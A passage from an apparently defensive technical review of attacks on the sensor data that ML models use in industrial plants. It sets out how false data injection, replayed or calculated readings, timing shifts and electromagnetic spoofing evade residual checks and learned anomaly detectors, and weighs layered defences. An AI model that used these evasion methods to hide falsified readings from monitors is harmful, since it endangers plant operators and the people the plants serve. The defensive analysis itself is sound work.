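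For maintenance, the simplest measure of harm is the number of missed repairs. Mode and colleagues describe a system that sends an alert when an engine's predicted life falls below a threshold. A repair is missed when the true remaining life is below that threshold but the prediction is still above it. In one of their examples, the predicted life jumped to around 200 cycles while the true figure was falling below 100. They argue that this could lead staff to put off urgent work, but they don't count how many engines would be affected. The CNN had the largest error, but its predictions jumped so far that staff would probably suspect a fault, so it might not have the most missed repairs.

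A common score for engine-life models, which *Do RUL explanations hold up?* still uses, comes closer to measuring harm by penalizing late warnings more than early ones. If d is the predicted life minus the true life, a late warning adds e^(d/10) − 1 to the score and an early one adds e^(−d/13) − 1. A warning 20 cycles late therefore adds 6.4, compared with 3.7 for one 20 cycles early. These penalties are still arbitrary, and a plant would do better to use its own costs. *Transformer-Based Predictive Maintenance for Risk-Aware Instrument Calibration* (2026) does something similar by comparing the total costs of maintenance policies, but it doesn't consider attacks. Running the same comparison on falsified readings would give the cost of an attack.

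For Londrina, the relevant harm is a shortfall of power the operator counted on. Root-mean-square error can't show this because it treats forecasts that are too high and too low the same. If the TCN's forecast were 14.7 kilowatts too high for an hour, the operator would be missing 14.7 kilowatt-hours, which any grid could replace. At a plant a thousand times larger, the same relative error would leave a gap of 14.7 megawatts. That could lead to anything from a slightly more expensive purchase to a power cut, depending on the grid's available reserve.

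## Judging whether false readings can hide a physical fault

Hiding a leak or an overflowing tank is usually harder than spoiling a forecast, because the fault changes several readings at once and the false readings have to agree with any the attacker can't change. Whether a fault can be hidden depends on which sensors respond to it and how they relate to one another, and a defender can sometimes calculate the answer.

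### False readings that fit the equations

Grid operators have long checked electricity meters against one another. A control centre can't measure every quantity it needs, so it estimates them from many overlapping meters. In the simplified linear model that engineers often use,

z = Hx + e,

where z holds the m meter readings, x holds the n unknown quantities, e is measurement error, and the matrix H records how each reading depends on each unknown. The usual estimate is

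x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz,

where W gives more weight to the more accurate meters. Software then works out what the meters should have shown, Hx̂, and subtracts it from what they did show. The difference, z − Hx̂, is the residual. If its length ‖z − Hx̂‖ exceeds a threshold τ, an alarm goes off.

This test assumes that bad readings disagree with good ones. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker can choose false readings that don't. If the attacker adds a = Hc to the readings, for any vector c, the residual stays exactly the same. The proof, which Liu, Ning and Reiter's longer version (2011) sets out, takes two lines:

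x̂′ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The estimate moves by c, and the predicted readings move by Hc, the same amount the attacker added. The meters show what they would have shown if the true state had been x + c, so comparing their readings cannot reveal the change.

Suppose three equally accurate meters measure the same flow and read 10.0, 10.1 and 9.9. H is then a column of three ones, and the estimate is the average of the readings. The table shows what happens when an attacker adds 3 to one, two or all three readings.

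| Meters falsified | Readings | Estimate | Sum of squared residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0, 10.1, 9.9 | 10 | 0.02 |
| One | 13.0, 10.1, 9.9 | 11 | 6.02 |
| Two | 13.0, 13.1, 9.9 | 12 | 6.62 |
| All three | 13.0, 13.1, 12.9 | 13 | 0.02 |

Changing all three meters leaves the sum at 0.02, though the estimate is now 13.

Changing two readings sets off the alarm, but the attack may still work. The largest residual, −2.1, belongs to the one meter that was not tampered with. A common way to clean up bad data is to discard the reading with the largest residual and estimate again, which here would leave the two false readings and an estimate of 13.05. *Data Attacks on Power Grids* (2015) studied attacks that rely on the software to discard good readings in this way. They need at most about half as many meters as an attack that raises no alarm. An operator who sees an alarm clear after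 automatic clean-up therefore can't assume that the software removed a false reading.

### What the attacker needs to know

In a real grid, each meter responds to only a few of the unknowns, so the attacker can leave most meters alone. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that falsifying 10 was usually enough to put a chosen error into one estimated quantity. They also proved that an attacker who controls any set of more than m − n meters can always find a change that stays hidden. For the three flow meters, m − n is 2, so the attacker needs all three.

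The attacker must know H, which depends on how the grid is connected and on the electrical properties of its lines. Maintenance and breakdowns often change the connections, and normally only the control centre has the current layout. Many of the meters are in guarded substations. The linear model is also an approximation that becomes less accurate for large grids, and experienced operators may notice anomalies that the residual test does not detect.

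Even so, the weakness applies well beyond electricity meters, because any check that tests only whether readings agree will accept false readings that agree. *A Hybrid Deep Autoencoders and Random Forest Framework* (Albarrak, Ghaleb and colleagues, 2026) still lists coordinated, gradual changes within a plausible range among those that can escape checks based on a physical model.

### Replayed and calculated readings against learned detectors

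A water plant rarely has an accurate matrix H, but it can train a detector on past readings to learn how levels, flows and pump states normally go together. With no equation to solve, an attacker can instead try to imitate normal data.

Erba and colleagues tested whether false readings can hide a physical fault from an autoencoder that raises an alarm when its average reconstruction error across all sensors gets too high. They used data from the WADI testbed, with 82 sensors, and from BATADAL, a simulated water distribution network with 43. A replay attacker sends readings from the same time on an earlier day. A white-box attacker uses the detector to work out the false values. A black-box attacker has only normal readings from the plant and trains a separate network to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones.

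The table shows the detector's recall, the share of attack readings it flags. In the "one controller" columns, the attacker can change only readings from sensors wired to a single PLC.

| Concealment | BATADAL, all sensors | BATADAL, one controller | WADI, all sensors | WADI, one controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Replay | 0 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| White-box | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
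| Black-box | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.36 |

Replay works very well when the attacker controls all the plant's readings, because the old readings are consistent with one another. On WADI, replay from a single controller is nearly useless, because the old readings don't match current readings from the rest of the plant and the detector detects the mismatch.

Replaying only some of a plant's sensors can make an attack harder to detect, so operators shouldn't assume that partial replay will raise alarms. The researchers' best-known claim is that replay raises more alarms than it prevents unless the attacker controls about 95% of the sensors. That claim comes from the simulated network, where replay began to help only at 40 of the 43 sensors, but it doesn't hold for every choice of sensors. In the same network, replaying just the sensors of one controller cut recall from 0.60 to 0.36, perhaps because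 those sensors describe one part of the process and so their readings stay consistent. On WADI, replaying as few as three well-chosen sensors reduced recall.

An attacker who calculates the false readings can tamper with far fewer sensors. The white-box attacker cut recall from 0.68 to 0.12 by falsifying 4 of WADI's 82 sensors, so the detector still flagged about one attack reading in eight. At one reading a second, a ten-minute attack with average recall would produce about 70 flagged readings, and an operator might need only one to notice the attack. Recall doesn't show how the flags were spread across attacks, so some attacks may have raised no alarms while others raised many.

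The black-box attacker also didn't need much data. With 5% of WADI's normal readings, about 16 hours, the attack brought recall down to 0.24, lower than the 0.31 it reached with the full two weeks. More data should not make the attack worse, so the difference is probably chance. Either way, limiting an intruder to a day of readings would have done little to protect this detector.

The false readings also worked on detectors they weren't made for. When Erba and colleagues fed the black-box data from the simulated network to an LSTM and a convolutional network, recall fell for both, with a larger drop for the LSTM. All three detectors, including the one the readings were made for, were neural networks that learned to reproduce normal readings from the same simulated network, so the result is weaker evidence about detectors that work on other principles. In *Security Aspects of Anomaly Detection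 for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Erba (2023) later extended the tests to several such detectors, including linear models and support vector machines.

The researchers then ran the attacks live on the WADI testbed. They caused five physical disturbances lasting between 1 and 22 minutes. The detector caught four of them without concealment and none with either kind of calculated concealment. Computing the black-box readings took about 5 milliseconds, well within the testbed's 10-second sampling interval. But the attacker in the live test controlled every sensor, and the results for 4 sensors or a single controller come only from recorded data.

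### How few sensors were enough at SWaT

Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019) set a stricter standard in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, counting an attack as hidden only if the detector raised no alarm from beginning to end. Their detector was an LSTM that predicted the next reading of each sensor in the SWaT water treatment plant and raised an alarm when the accumulated prediction error exceeded a threshold.

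| | Level and flow sensors only | With pump and valve states |
|---|---|---|
| Signals monitored | 12 | 26 |
| Attacks detected, out of 34 | 24 | 29 |
| Of those, attacks the researchers could hide | 23 | 27 |
| Average number of signals falsified | 2.87 | 3.74 |
| Hidden attacks that also fooled a retrained detector | 18 | 15 |

Replay was much less efficient. It required falsifying an average of 10.26 signals when the detector also watched pumps and valves, and it failed on six attacks. It worked on only two attacks when the attacker could falsify only levels and flows and the detector still saw the true pump and valve states. For example, a flow reading recorded yesterday while a pump was off contradicts the pump's current report that it is running.

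Hiding an attack required falsifying an average of 1.4 sensors when the attack had disturbed fewer than six of the level and flow sensors, and 5.63 when it had disturbed six or more. A fault that affects many sensors is harder to hide, which suggests that a plant gains most from adding sensors near faults that currently show up in only one or two.

In one case, an attack meant to drain a tank had triggered alarms on four sensors, and researchers silenced all four alarms by falsifying the readings of just one of those sensors, which measured the tank's level. The other three still sent true readings, but the detector used the false level to predict what those readings should be, so its predictions moved towards the true, abnormal values. A learned detector can use a true reading to expose a false one only if its prediction for the true reading doesn't depend too much on the false one.

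Zizzo and colleagues assume a strong attacker who knows the detector completely and can predict how the plant will behave during the attack, apart from random sensor noise. That noise exposed the few attacks they failed to hide. The number hidden fell to 15 of 27 when the detector was retrained with the same design and training data, which shows how much the attacker's success depended on having the exact model.

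The attacker changes readings only on their way to the detector, so the controllers still receive true values. Zizzo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the false data had to both deceive the detector and carry out the physical attack through the controller. That study found no effective attack, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector and of future readings. Where the detector gets its data therefore matters, because an attacker may be able to falsify the detector's data without affecting the controller if that data branches off after the point where the controller reads the sensor.

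Both studies rest on a small number of faults. Umer, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) point out in *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* that SWaT's 36 attacks were all designed by hand, and they generated 117,960 candidate patterns from the same data. Some of the patterns they tried on the plant had no effect, so the number of distinct dangerous faults is much smaller than that, but surely more than 36. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) notes that the original attacks were also mostly undisguised, so a detector's published score on SWaT mostly measures how well it finds faults that nobody tried to hide.

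### Changing when data arrives

An attacker can mislead some detectors without altering any values. Many network intrusion detectors group traffic into short windows and judge each window by totals and averages, which change when a message moves from one window to the next. In *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026) tested this on three types of detector, using recorded traffic from two industrial datasets. The attacker in their study controls only the timing of its own malicious traffic, and does not see the detector, send it trial inputs or collect normal traffic from the plant.

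The effect of the timing shifts ranged from none to almost complete evasion. In one dataset, they affected at most about 1% of windows for five of the seven types of malicious traffic. At the largest shift, one second, a neural network missed 41% of the ransomware windows it had previously caught. In the other dataset, it missed 96% of the windows from a slow denial-of-service attack. The attack works only on traffic that spans several windows and has messages close enough to a window boundary to move across it.

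The 96% should be read with caution because shifting the timing can leave a window with no traffic, and the researchers' main measure counts an emptied window as evasion even though the detector never evaluated it. Larger shifts were also easier to catch. Four timing checks together missed 84% of the altered traffic when shifts were limited to a tenth of a second, but only 34% when they could reach a full second. Most of that improvement came from a check that compares messages' actual and expected arrival times.

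This evidence concerns detectors that watch network traffic, and Ennaji and colleagues leave shifting several sensors relative to one another to future work. But the idea also applies to physical readings. If a tank is losing 2 centimetres a minute, a level reading that arrives five minutes late and is treated as current is 10 centimetres too high. The number itself is unchanged, so a signature on the value alone would still be valid. Ennaji and colleagues also describe earlier research on power grids in which spoofed GPS signals gave measurements the wrong timestamps, making faults harder to detect and locate. In a fast-moving process, the defender should count a sensor as falsifiable if an attacker can delay its readings.

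### Calculating the smallest set of sensors

All of these results suggest the same calculation for a defender. For a given fault F, let z_F be the readings that the plant would produce during the fault, and let s be the detector's alarm score. The number to find is

k*(F) = min ‖a‖₀ such that s(z_F + a) ≤ τ,

with a = 0 for any sensor the attacker can't change. In words, it is the fewest sensors an attacker must falsify to keep the alarm silent during that fault. An attacker limited to k sensors can hide the fault only if k is at least k*(F). *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), a survey, calls a limit on the number of compromised sensors the only practical assumption for this kind of analysis, because plants are spread out and attackers have limited resources.

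Since 2010, researchers have studied a closely related number for linear systems, called the security index. A meter's security index is the fewest meters, including that one, that an attacker must falsify to change its reading without affecting the residual. *Efficient Computations of a Security Index for False Data Attacks* (Hendrickx, Johansson and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with five meters and three unknowns. Ignoring signs, meter 1 measures x₁ + x₂, meters 2 and 3 measure x₁, meter 4 measures x₁ − x₃, and meter 5 measures x₂. The indices of meters 1 to 5 are 2, 3, 3, 1 and 2.

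Meter 4 has an index of 1 because no other meter's reading depends on x₃. If meter 4 gives a false reading, the software registers a change in x₃, and no other reading conflicts with it. A standard redundancy check would also single out meter 4, but it wouldn't show that meters 1 and 5 are weaker than 2 and 3.

Only the first row of this table comes from Hendrickx and colleagues. The other rows apply the same equations with one extra meter. "Protected" means the attacker can't falsify that meter's readings.

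| Added sensor | Meter 1 | Meter 2 | Meter 3 | Meter 4 | Meter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| x₃, unprotected | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| x₃, protected | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| x₁ + x₂ + x₃, unprotected | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| x₁ + x₂ + x₃, protected | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Adding an unprotected sensor raises an index by at most 1, because the attacker can falsify the new sensor along with the old set. A protected sensor can raise it by much more. If meter 4 matters most, the best purchase is a protected sensor for x₃, which raises meter 4's index from 1 to 4. If the aim is to strengthen the weakest meter in the system, the protected sensor that responds to all three unknowns is better, since it leaves no index below 3. *From Control System Security Indices to Attack Identifiability* (Sandberg and Teixeira, 2016) covers the extreme case in which each sensor could reveal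 the whole state of the system by itself, so an attacker would have to falsify all of them to stay hidden.

They also prove that an operator can work out the true value of a falsified signal only if the attacker controls fewer than half as many signals as that signal's index. The three flow meters have an index of 3, so the operator can identify a single false meter by comparing it with the other two. If two meters are falsified to agree with each other, the accurate one appears to be false.

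### Why the fault changes the answer

A fault can be easy to hide even when the security index is high. Suppose the three flow meters sit one after another along a pipe carrying 10 units, and a leak after the first meter loses 3, so the meters read 10, 7 and 7. An attacker would have to falsify all three readings to move the estimate unnoticed in a healthy pipe, but can hide this leak just by changing the 10 to a 7.

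The leak has already lowered the second and third readings from 10 to 7, so the attacker only has to change the first to 7. Adding a fourth meter after the leak doesn't change this. Adding it before the leak gives readings of 10, 10, 7 and 7, so the attacker has to change two. Protecting the first of the three original meters also forces the attacker to change two readings, because both of the others must be raised to 10. If a meter on each side of the leak is protected, the attacker can't hide the leak.

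The defender won't know where the leak will be. However many meters are in the row, a leak just after the first one leaves only that meter on one side, so it is better to put two at each end. The calculation has to cover every fault the operator wants to detect, and the lowest result shows where the next sensor is most useful.

Those two meters at the end of the pipe should also report through different controllers, so that falsifying both takes two break-ins. Counting controllers instead of sensors makes the search much shorter. There are about 1.75 million ways to choose 4 of WADI's 82 sensors, but only seven combinations of three controllers. *Cyber Risk Analysis of Combined Data Attacks Against Power System State Estimation* (2017) generalizes this to power grids by letting meters differ in how hard they are to attack. It also finds that letting the attacker block some readings, instead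 of falsifying them, doesn't reduce the number of meters needed.

### How far to trust the number

Finding the security index is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large system. Hendrickx and colleagues found a fast, exact method for grids in which every line and every junction has a meter. For other systems, engineers can use general optimisation software or accept an approximate answer. Protected sensors are easy to include by requiring the attacker's change to be zero at those meters, as *On the Exact Solution to a Smart Grid Cyber-Security Analysis Problem* (2012) does.

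Shinohara, Johansson and Sandberg (2025) prove in *Security Index from Input/Output Data* that an operator can calculate the exact security index from recorded commands and readings, without a model of the plant. The proof assumes that the plant is linear, the readings have no noise, and the commands varied enough to show how the plant responds. An attacker with the same records could presumably do the same calculation, which is another reason to be wary of assuming that attackers don't know H.

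The practical method for a learned detector, used by Zizzo and colleagues, is to let the attacker falsify one sensor, then add others until the alarm stops, and finally remove any that have become unnecessary. This shows that a certain number of sensors is enough to hide the fault, but not that fewer would fail. If three are enough, the defender should treat three as the most an attacker with the same knowledge would need.

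Small changes in the assumptions can also lower the number of signals an attacker must falsify. The security index requires the residual to stay exactly the same, but a real alarm tolerates some error, and Liu and colleagues showed that attackers can use this tolerance to inject larger errors. Unmeasured disturbances also help the attacker. Sandberg and Teixeira show that when a system has at least as many unknown disturbances as sensors, falsifying one signal may be enough, because some combination of disturbances could explain it. In a water network without customer meters, for example, a false tank level could look like the effect of heavy use.

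The forecaster at the Londrina solar plant has a single input, so k* is 1 for any fault that shows up in it. Suppose that the plant monitored each of its six inverters separately and an attacker tried to hide the failure of one by reporting normal output for it. The false reading would be consistent with the readings from the other five. It would also be consistent with those from a separate sunlight sensor, although such a sensor could expose a false forecast input, so k* would still be 1. A meter at the grid connection would expose the false reading, because the true total would be less than the sum of the six reported outputs. If the meter sent its readings by another route, the attacker would have to compromise both routes.

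## Arranging defences along the data path

A sensor that an attacker can't falsify helps expose false readings from other sensors. Protecting such a sensor takes several safeguards, because no single safeguard covers the whole path from the physical process to the model.

### At the sensor

An attacker can falsify a reading before any computer handles it. Yang, Dan and colleagues (2024), in *ReThink*, used electromagnetic interference from 100–150 centimetres away to distort the readings of voltage and current sensors inside five commercial solar inverters, which convert direct current from the panels into alternating current for the grid. The inverters' controllers acted on the false values, which let the researchers shut an inverter down, reduce its output or damage it. They also tested the attack on a working rural microgrid.

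*Hierarchical Sensor-Spoofing Defence Framework for Networked DC Microgrids via Cyber-Physical Coordination* (2026) models this kind of interference as a bias added to the reading:

y = x + φ,

where x is the true voltage or current, φ is the bias and y is what the sensor reports. The plant's electronics only ever receive y. If a device signs y, the signature is valid, and an encrypted link then delivers y unchanged. A signature shows which device sent a number and that nobody has altered it since, but it can't show that the number is true. A physically deceived sensor therefore passes every later check of origin or integrity.

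Fences, locked cabinets and shielding are the direct defences. The attacker in *ReThink* has to come within a few metres of the inverter or leave a disguised transmitter there, and a fence makes both harder. But Yang and colleagues point out that most solar inverters are in unguarded places such as rooftops, back gardens and deserts. The inverters they tested already met the standards for electromagnetic compatibility, but those standards address accidental interference, not deliberate attacks. Manufacturers can make new circuit boards less sensitive at extra cost, but this doesn't protect inverters that are already installed.

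This attacker needs only an inverter of the same model to practise on, not data from the plant. But the experiments did not target a forecast, and adding a calculated perturbation to each reading would require much finer control. Because the controller uses the same sensors, interference can also change the plant's actual output, so a forecaster might receive a mixture of real losses and false figures. A separate meter at the grid connection would help to distinguish the two.

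### Signing readings at the source

A useful signature covers the reading's value, the sensor's identity, the time and a running count. The receiver can then reject readings that are forged, altered in transit or replayed. A gap in the count shows that a reading is missing. An intruder who controls the signing device can still pass all these checks, because the device will sign whatever the intruder gives it.

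Secure versions of common industrial protocols have offered signing since the early 2000s, but many plants don't use them. CISA interviewed operators in five sectors to find out why and published the results in February 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, cost was a primary barrier. Upgrading a component to support secure communication can cost as much as the original component, sometimes with licence fees on top. Most of the operators also had difficulty managing keys and certificates, and many needed outside help.

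Operators also worried that signing would interfere with the process. Some protection messages in electrical substations must arrive within 3 milliseconds, and an old processor may not be able to sign them in time. That is a good reason not to sign those messages, but it doesn't apply to a solar plant's readings that arrive every 15 minutes. Operators also feared that a device would drop a critical safety message because a certificate had expired. A plant can sign its messages and leave them readable, but many operators assumed that secure communication meant encrypting everything, which would make faults harder to trace.

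If a device can't sign its readings, a plant can put a gateway next to it to sign them, which operators call wrapping. The signature only protects readings from the gateway onward, so a false value that enters between the sensor and the gateway still gets a valid signature. The gateway should therefore be as close to the sensor as the wiring allows, ideally in the same locked cabinet.

### Encrypting the link

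Encryption stops people from listening, and an authenticated link also stops them from altering or inserting messages between its two ends. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published in January 2026 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and seven partner agencies, warns particularly about wireless networks, whose signals extend beyond the site boundary and so can't be protected by a fence. The wireless network is therefore an obvious first place to defend at the Londrina solar plant.

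Older field networks may lack the bandwidth for the extra data, and their devices may lack the processing power. Secure protocols can also have flaws. *Threat Analysis of Industrial Internet of Things Devices* mentions that researchers found numerous flaws in OPC UA, an encrypted protocol commonly used to replace older ones.

Official advice differs on how secret sensor readings need to be. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) says that frequently updated process values are often less sensitive, and that they are not worth encrypting where computing power is scarce. CISA's December 2025 principles on AI say that a model may retain such values long after the plant would have discarded them, so protecting them can matter. Both positions are compatible with signing readings inside the plant and encrypting them once they leave it, and the 2026 guide calls for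 encryption on links into and out of the control network.

### Dividing the network and sending data one way

Segmentation divides a network into parts separated by firewalls or similar barriers, so that an intruder on the office network can't go straight to the controllers. Operators told CISA that segmentation's costs were more predictable than those of secure protocols. It also suits old equipment, because the barrier sits outside the device. But CISA warns that staff can misconfigure the barriers or let too much traffic through them. NCSC says that obsolete products should not serve as security controls, which rules out using a ten-year-old gateway as the firewall. A device with its own mobile connection to the cloud bypasses the barriers.

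A data diode goes further, with hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. If it only lets data out of the plant, an intruder in the cloud can't use that link to send anything back to the controllers. False readings can still leave through it, so it doesn't protect the model. NCSC says a diode ensures only the direction of the data. An outbound diode also blocks legitimate commands, which would be a problem at Londrina if staff control any equipment through the vendor's cloud.

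One-way transfer helps protect stored data. NCSC recommends sending a copy of the historian's data one way into a buffer network between the plant and the office, and having office systems query only the copy. An intruder on the office network may still reach the copy and poison a model trained on it, but the original stays intact, and comparing the two would reveal the changes.

NCSC also recommends checking messages at each trust boundary against a schema, which lists the permitted fields, formats and values. A schema that accounts for the time of day could reject solar output reported at midnight, but it would accept a noon reading that is 5% too high.

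### Permissions and stored readings in the cloud

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the permissions its job requires. At Londrina, the program that receives readings could add new ones but not edit old ones, and the forecasting program could only read them. The vendor's administrators could have write access only during a stated maintenance period. Somebody who stole the forecasting program's password could then copy the archive but not change it. Somebody with the receiving program's password could still add false readings, and an administrator with full rights could do almost anything.

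The main obstacle is often that someone else owns the cloud. CISA advises operators to keep training data within their organisation's control and to find out how vendors use it, including any use from abroad. The university would have to settle this in its contract with the plant's vendor. Inside a plant, old equipment may support only one account that all operators share. A second login factor may then be possible only at a jump host, a well-protected computer that all remote users must go through.

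Signatures can protect readings in the cloud too, but only if the forecasting program checks them itself. If the cloud platform checks each signature on arrival and then discards it, anyone with write access can alter the reading afterwards. Platforms often average readings, fill gaps or convert units, and any of these makes the signature invalid. The plant therefore has to keep the signed originals and do this processing only after the check, which may mean rewriting older software. An intruder who controls the forecasting program can skip the check.

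### What official guidance asks for

The December 2025 principles, by nine agencies from seven countries, cover adding AI to industrial systems. The April 2026 guide, by CISA and four US departments and agencies, covers zero trust, which grants access based on identity and risk instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. The guide is mainly for US government organisations, but others can use it. The table sorts some of the advice by purpose.

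| Purpose | Principles on AI (2025) | Zero trust guide (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Data integrity | Control who can view or modify data; log access and changes; push data out of the plant so that AI systems need no lasting access to it | Sign messages; put secure gateways around old protocols; watch for messages that arrive too often |
| Human oversight | Involve operators in critical decisions; train them to check AI outputs against other sensors or their own senses | Have engineering, safety and operations staff review changes |
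| Failsafes | Be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control; plan how to bypass the AI system | Keep emergency access for operators; design each part of the network to run without outside connections |

Only the recommended data-integrity measures make a false reading less likely to reach the model. Oversight and failsafes limit what happens afterwards, and they can fail for the same reason as the model if they rely on the same false readings. For example, an operator who checks a forecast against those readings before approving it adds little protection. Checking it against another sensor is better, provided that sensor's data takes a different route.

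CISA also suggests setting thresholds at which a plant stops using an AI system and returns to an older method. But staff learn that a forecast was wrong only after the period it covers, and a simple substitute such as "the same as yesterday" may use the same falsified data. An estimate from an independent weather service would be a safer fallback for Londrina, even if it were normally less accurate.

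Although the 2025 principles mention adversarial inputs in their advice on updating threat models, most of the relevant advice is ordinary industrial security. This is reasonable for this threat, because an attacker without access can't deliver a perturbation. But the advice doesn't cover how to handle a signed, authorised reading that is false.

### How much several layers help

Suppose a plant has three safeguards and each misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share of attacks that gets through all three is

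0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that the attacker has stolen one credential that opens all three. With c for that chance, m for the share each layer otherwise misses and n for the number of layers, the result is

c + (1 − c)mⁿ = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051, or 5.1%.

That is about 50 times as many successful attacks, nearly all of them due to the shared credential. These figures are illustrative, but they show which improvements would help.

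| Arrangement | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 0.1% |
| Three layers, 5% chance of a credential that opens all | 5.1% |
| The same, plus a fourth layer that misses 10% and opens with the same credential | 5.0% |
| The same three, with the chance of a stolen credential cut to 2.5% | 2.6% |
| The same three, plus a separate layer that misses 50% | 2.5% |
| The same three, plus a separate layer that misses 10% | 0.5% |

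A mediocre safeguard that shares nothing with the others does much more good here than an excellent one behind the same password.

Testing the layers one at a time won't reveal a weakness they share, because each layer's result would look the same if the layers were independent. If each of three layers misses 10% of attacks, and half of those misses come from a shared credential, about 5% of attacks get through all three. A defender has to check what the layers have in common, or test them together with one stolen account.

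CISA lists domains and credentials shared between office and industrial networks as one way for intruders to move between them, and advises against connecting the two login systems directly. Defensive layers can also share a supplier, an administrator or a software flaw. The wind and solar farms attacked in Poland used one type of device as both firewall and remote-access gateway, so a single machine served as both layers.

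Some official advice deliberately creates a shared point of failure. NCSC recommends centralising remote access, and CISA recommends a jump host as the only way in. One well-maintained entry point is probably safer than six neglected ones, because staff can patch and monitor it properly. But if every later safeguard accepts anyone who comes through it, the plant has only one layer of defence against a remote attacker. The cloud store and the forecasting program should therefore still require separate logins.

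The calculation also assumes that misses are random, with every attack having the same 10% chance of getting past each layer. But some kinds of attack get past every layer of a given type. Signatures, encrypted links and cloud permissions, for example, all let through a reading from a deceived sensor, however many of them are added.

### Why blocking one step may not be enough

A defender can stop the exact sequence of steps that Santana and colleagues describe by blocking any one of them, but an attacker can often use a different sequence.

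In their sequence, the attacker needs past data to train a substitute model and, later, access to live inputs. If each required a separate break-in with an independent 10% chance of success, the attacker would get both 1% of the time. At Londrina, however, a single break-in at the vendor's cloud could give both, so the chance would be 10%.

Other attacks don't need the archive, so even guarding it perfectly would not stop them. In the tests on simulated engines, crude false readings badly distorted predictions, and attacks built with substitute models trained on other engines' data could do as much damage as those built with a model trained on the target's own. Someone who interferes with a sensor doesn't need any data from the plant.

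In all these attacks, a false reading reaches the model's input, which is the best argument for the last check that Santana and colleagues recommend there. The check still has to be separate from the rest of the system. If it runs in the vendor's cloud under the same account as the forecasting program, one intruder could alter the readings and switch off the check.

Blocking even one step of an attack is useful because it may force the attacker onto a harder or more noticeable route, but the defender has to count the routes that remain.

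### Choosing the next layer

NCSC acknowledges that organisations may not be able to do everything at once. It suggests they consider how important the device is to operations, whether a failsafe or spare system exists, how long the change would take with the available money, and which attackers are active. It also warns that the cheapest option may not have the most impact.

One way to apply this is to list the routes to the model's input, estimate the chance of a successful attack by each, and calculate how much each safeguard would reduce the total. The table shows this for Londrina with invented figures. The assumed yearly chances are 3% for an intruder with a stolen cloud account, 0.5% for an insider at the vendor, 1% for a rogue device on the wireless network and 0.1% for interference with the sensors, which total about 4.6%. Reductions are in percentage points.

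| Safeguard | Cost (units) | Stolen account | Insider | Wireless | Sensor | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second login factor for the cloud | 1 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Encrypted, authenticated wireless network | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Readings signed as they leave the plant, checked by the forecasting program | 4 | 2.7 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 3.15 |
| Shielded inverters | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

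Signing reduces risk more than any other single safeguard. But with a budget of four units, the second login factor and the wireless encryption together remove 3.3 points and leave two units unspent. Because the safeguards' effects overlap, the defender should recalculate after each purchase. For example, once the login factor has reduced the risk from stolen accounts to 0.6%, signing removes only about 1 more point.

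Small changes in the estimates can reverse the choice. If the insider's chance were 0.7% instead of 0.5%, signing alone would remove slightly more risk than the cheaper pair. *Threat Analysis of Industrial Internet of Things Devices* calls insider attacks the major threat to OT, so the higher figure is reasonable. It makes sense to try a range of values and prefer a safeguard that does well across most of them. A check in front of the model would reduce the risk from all four routes, and would remove about 2.3 points even if it caught only half of the attacks.

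The budget should depend on the possible harm. A bad forecast at a plant as small as Londrina costs little, so the login factor and the wireless encryption may be the only defences worth buying. An operator that forecasts for hundreds of such plants through the same cloud would have a much stronger case for signing every reading.

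## Building a detector in front of the model

A detector placed directly in front of the model checks the same numbers the model will use, so it has a chance of catching an attack no matter which hop the intruder broke into.

A detector in front of the model works only if nobody can change the data after the check. The detector should therefore run after any averaging, gap-filling or unit conversion, and pass the window of readings it has checked straight to the model. If the detector and the model each fetch the readings from cloud storage, a minute apart, an intruder with write access can supply true values to the detector and false ones to the model.

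A detector this late in the data path often has little to analyze except the readings themselves. At the Londrina solar plant, these are a single series of power readings.

### The Londrina detector, step by step

The detector that Santana and colleagues built works in four steps:

1. It cuts the stream of readings into windows of the same length as the forecaster's input.
2. It reduces each window to a profile of 11 statistics.
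3. A one-class classifier, trained only on legitimate windows, accepts or rejects the profile.
4. The forecaster receives the window if the classifier accepts it. Otherwise it receives the most recent accepted window instead.

Training on legitimate data alone suits a plant, which seldom has recordings of past attacks.

Seven of the statistics are simple: the minimum, mean, median, maximum and standard deviation, and the ratios of the mean and the minimum to the maximum. The other four (entropy, correlation, the Hurst exponent and the related detrended fluctuation analysis) depend on the order of the readings. The Hurst exponent, for example, is high when a rise tends to lead to further rises, and low when rises and falls alternate. A perturbation that raised one reading and lowered the next would reduce it, even if the mean hardly changed. The researchers ranked the Hurst exponent as the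 most useful statistic. The two based on the minimum contributed little, perhaps because any window that includes a night normally has a minimum of zero.

The researchers tried two classifiers. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the legitimate profiles and rejects whatever falls outside. One way to write this is as a search for the smallest sphere, with centre c and radius R, that holds most of the n training profiles zᵢ:

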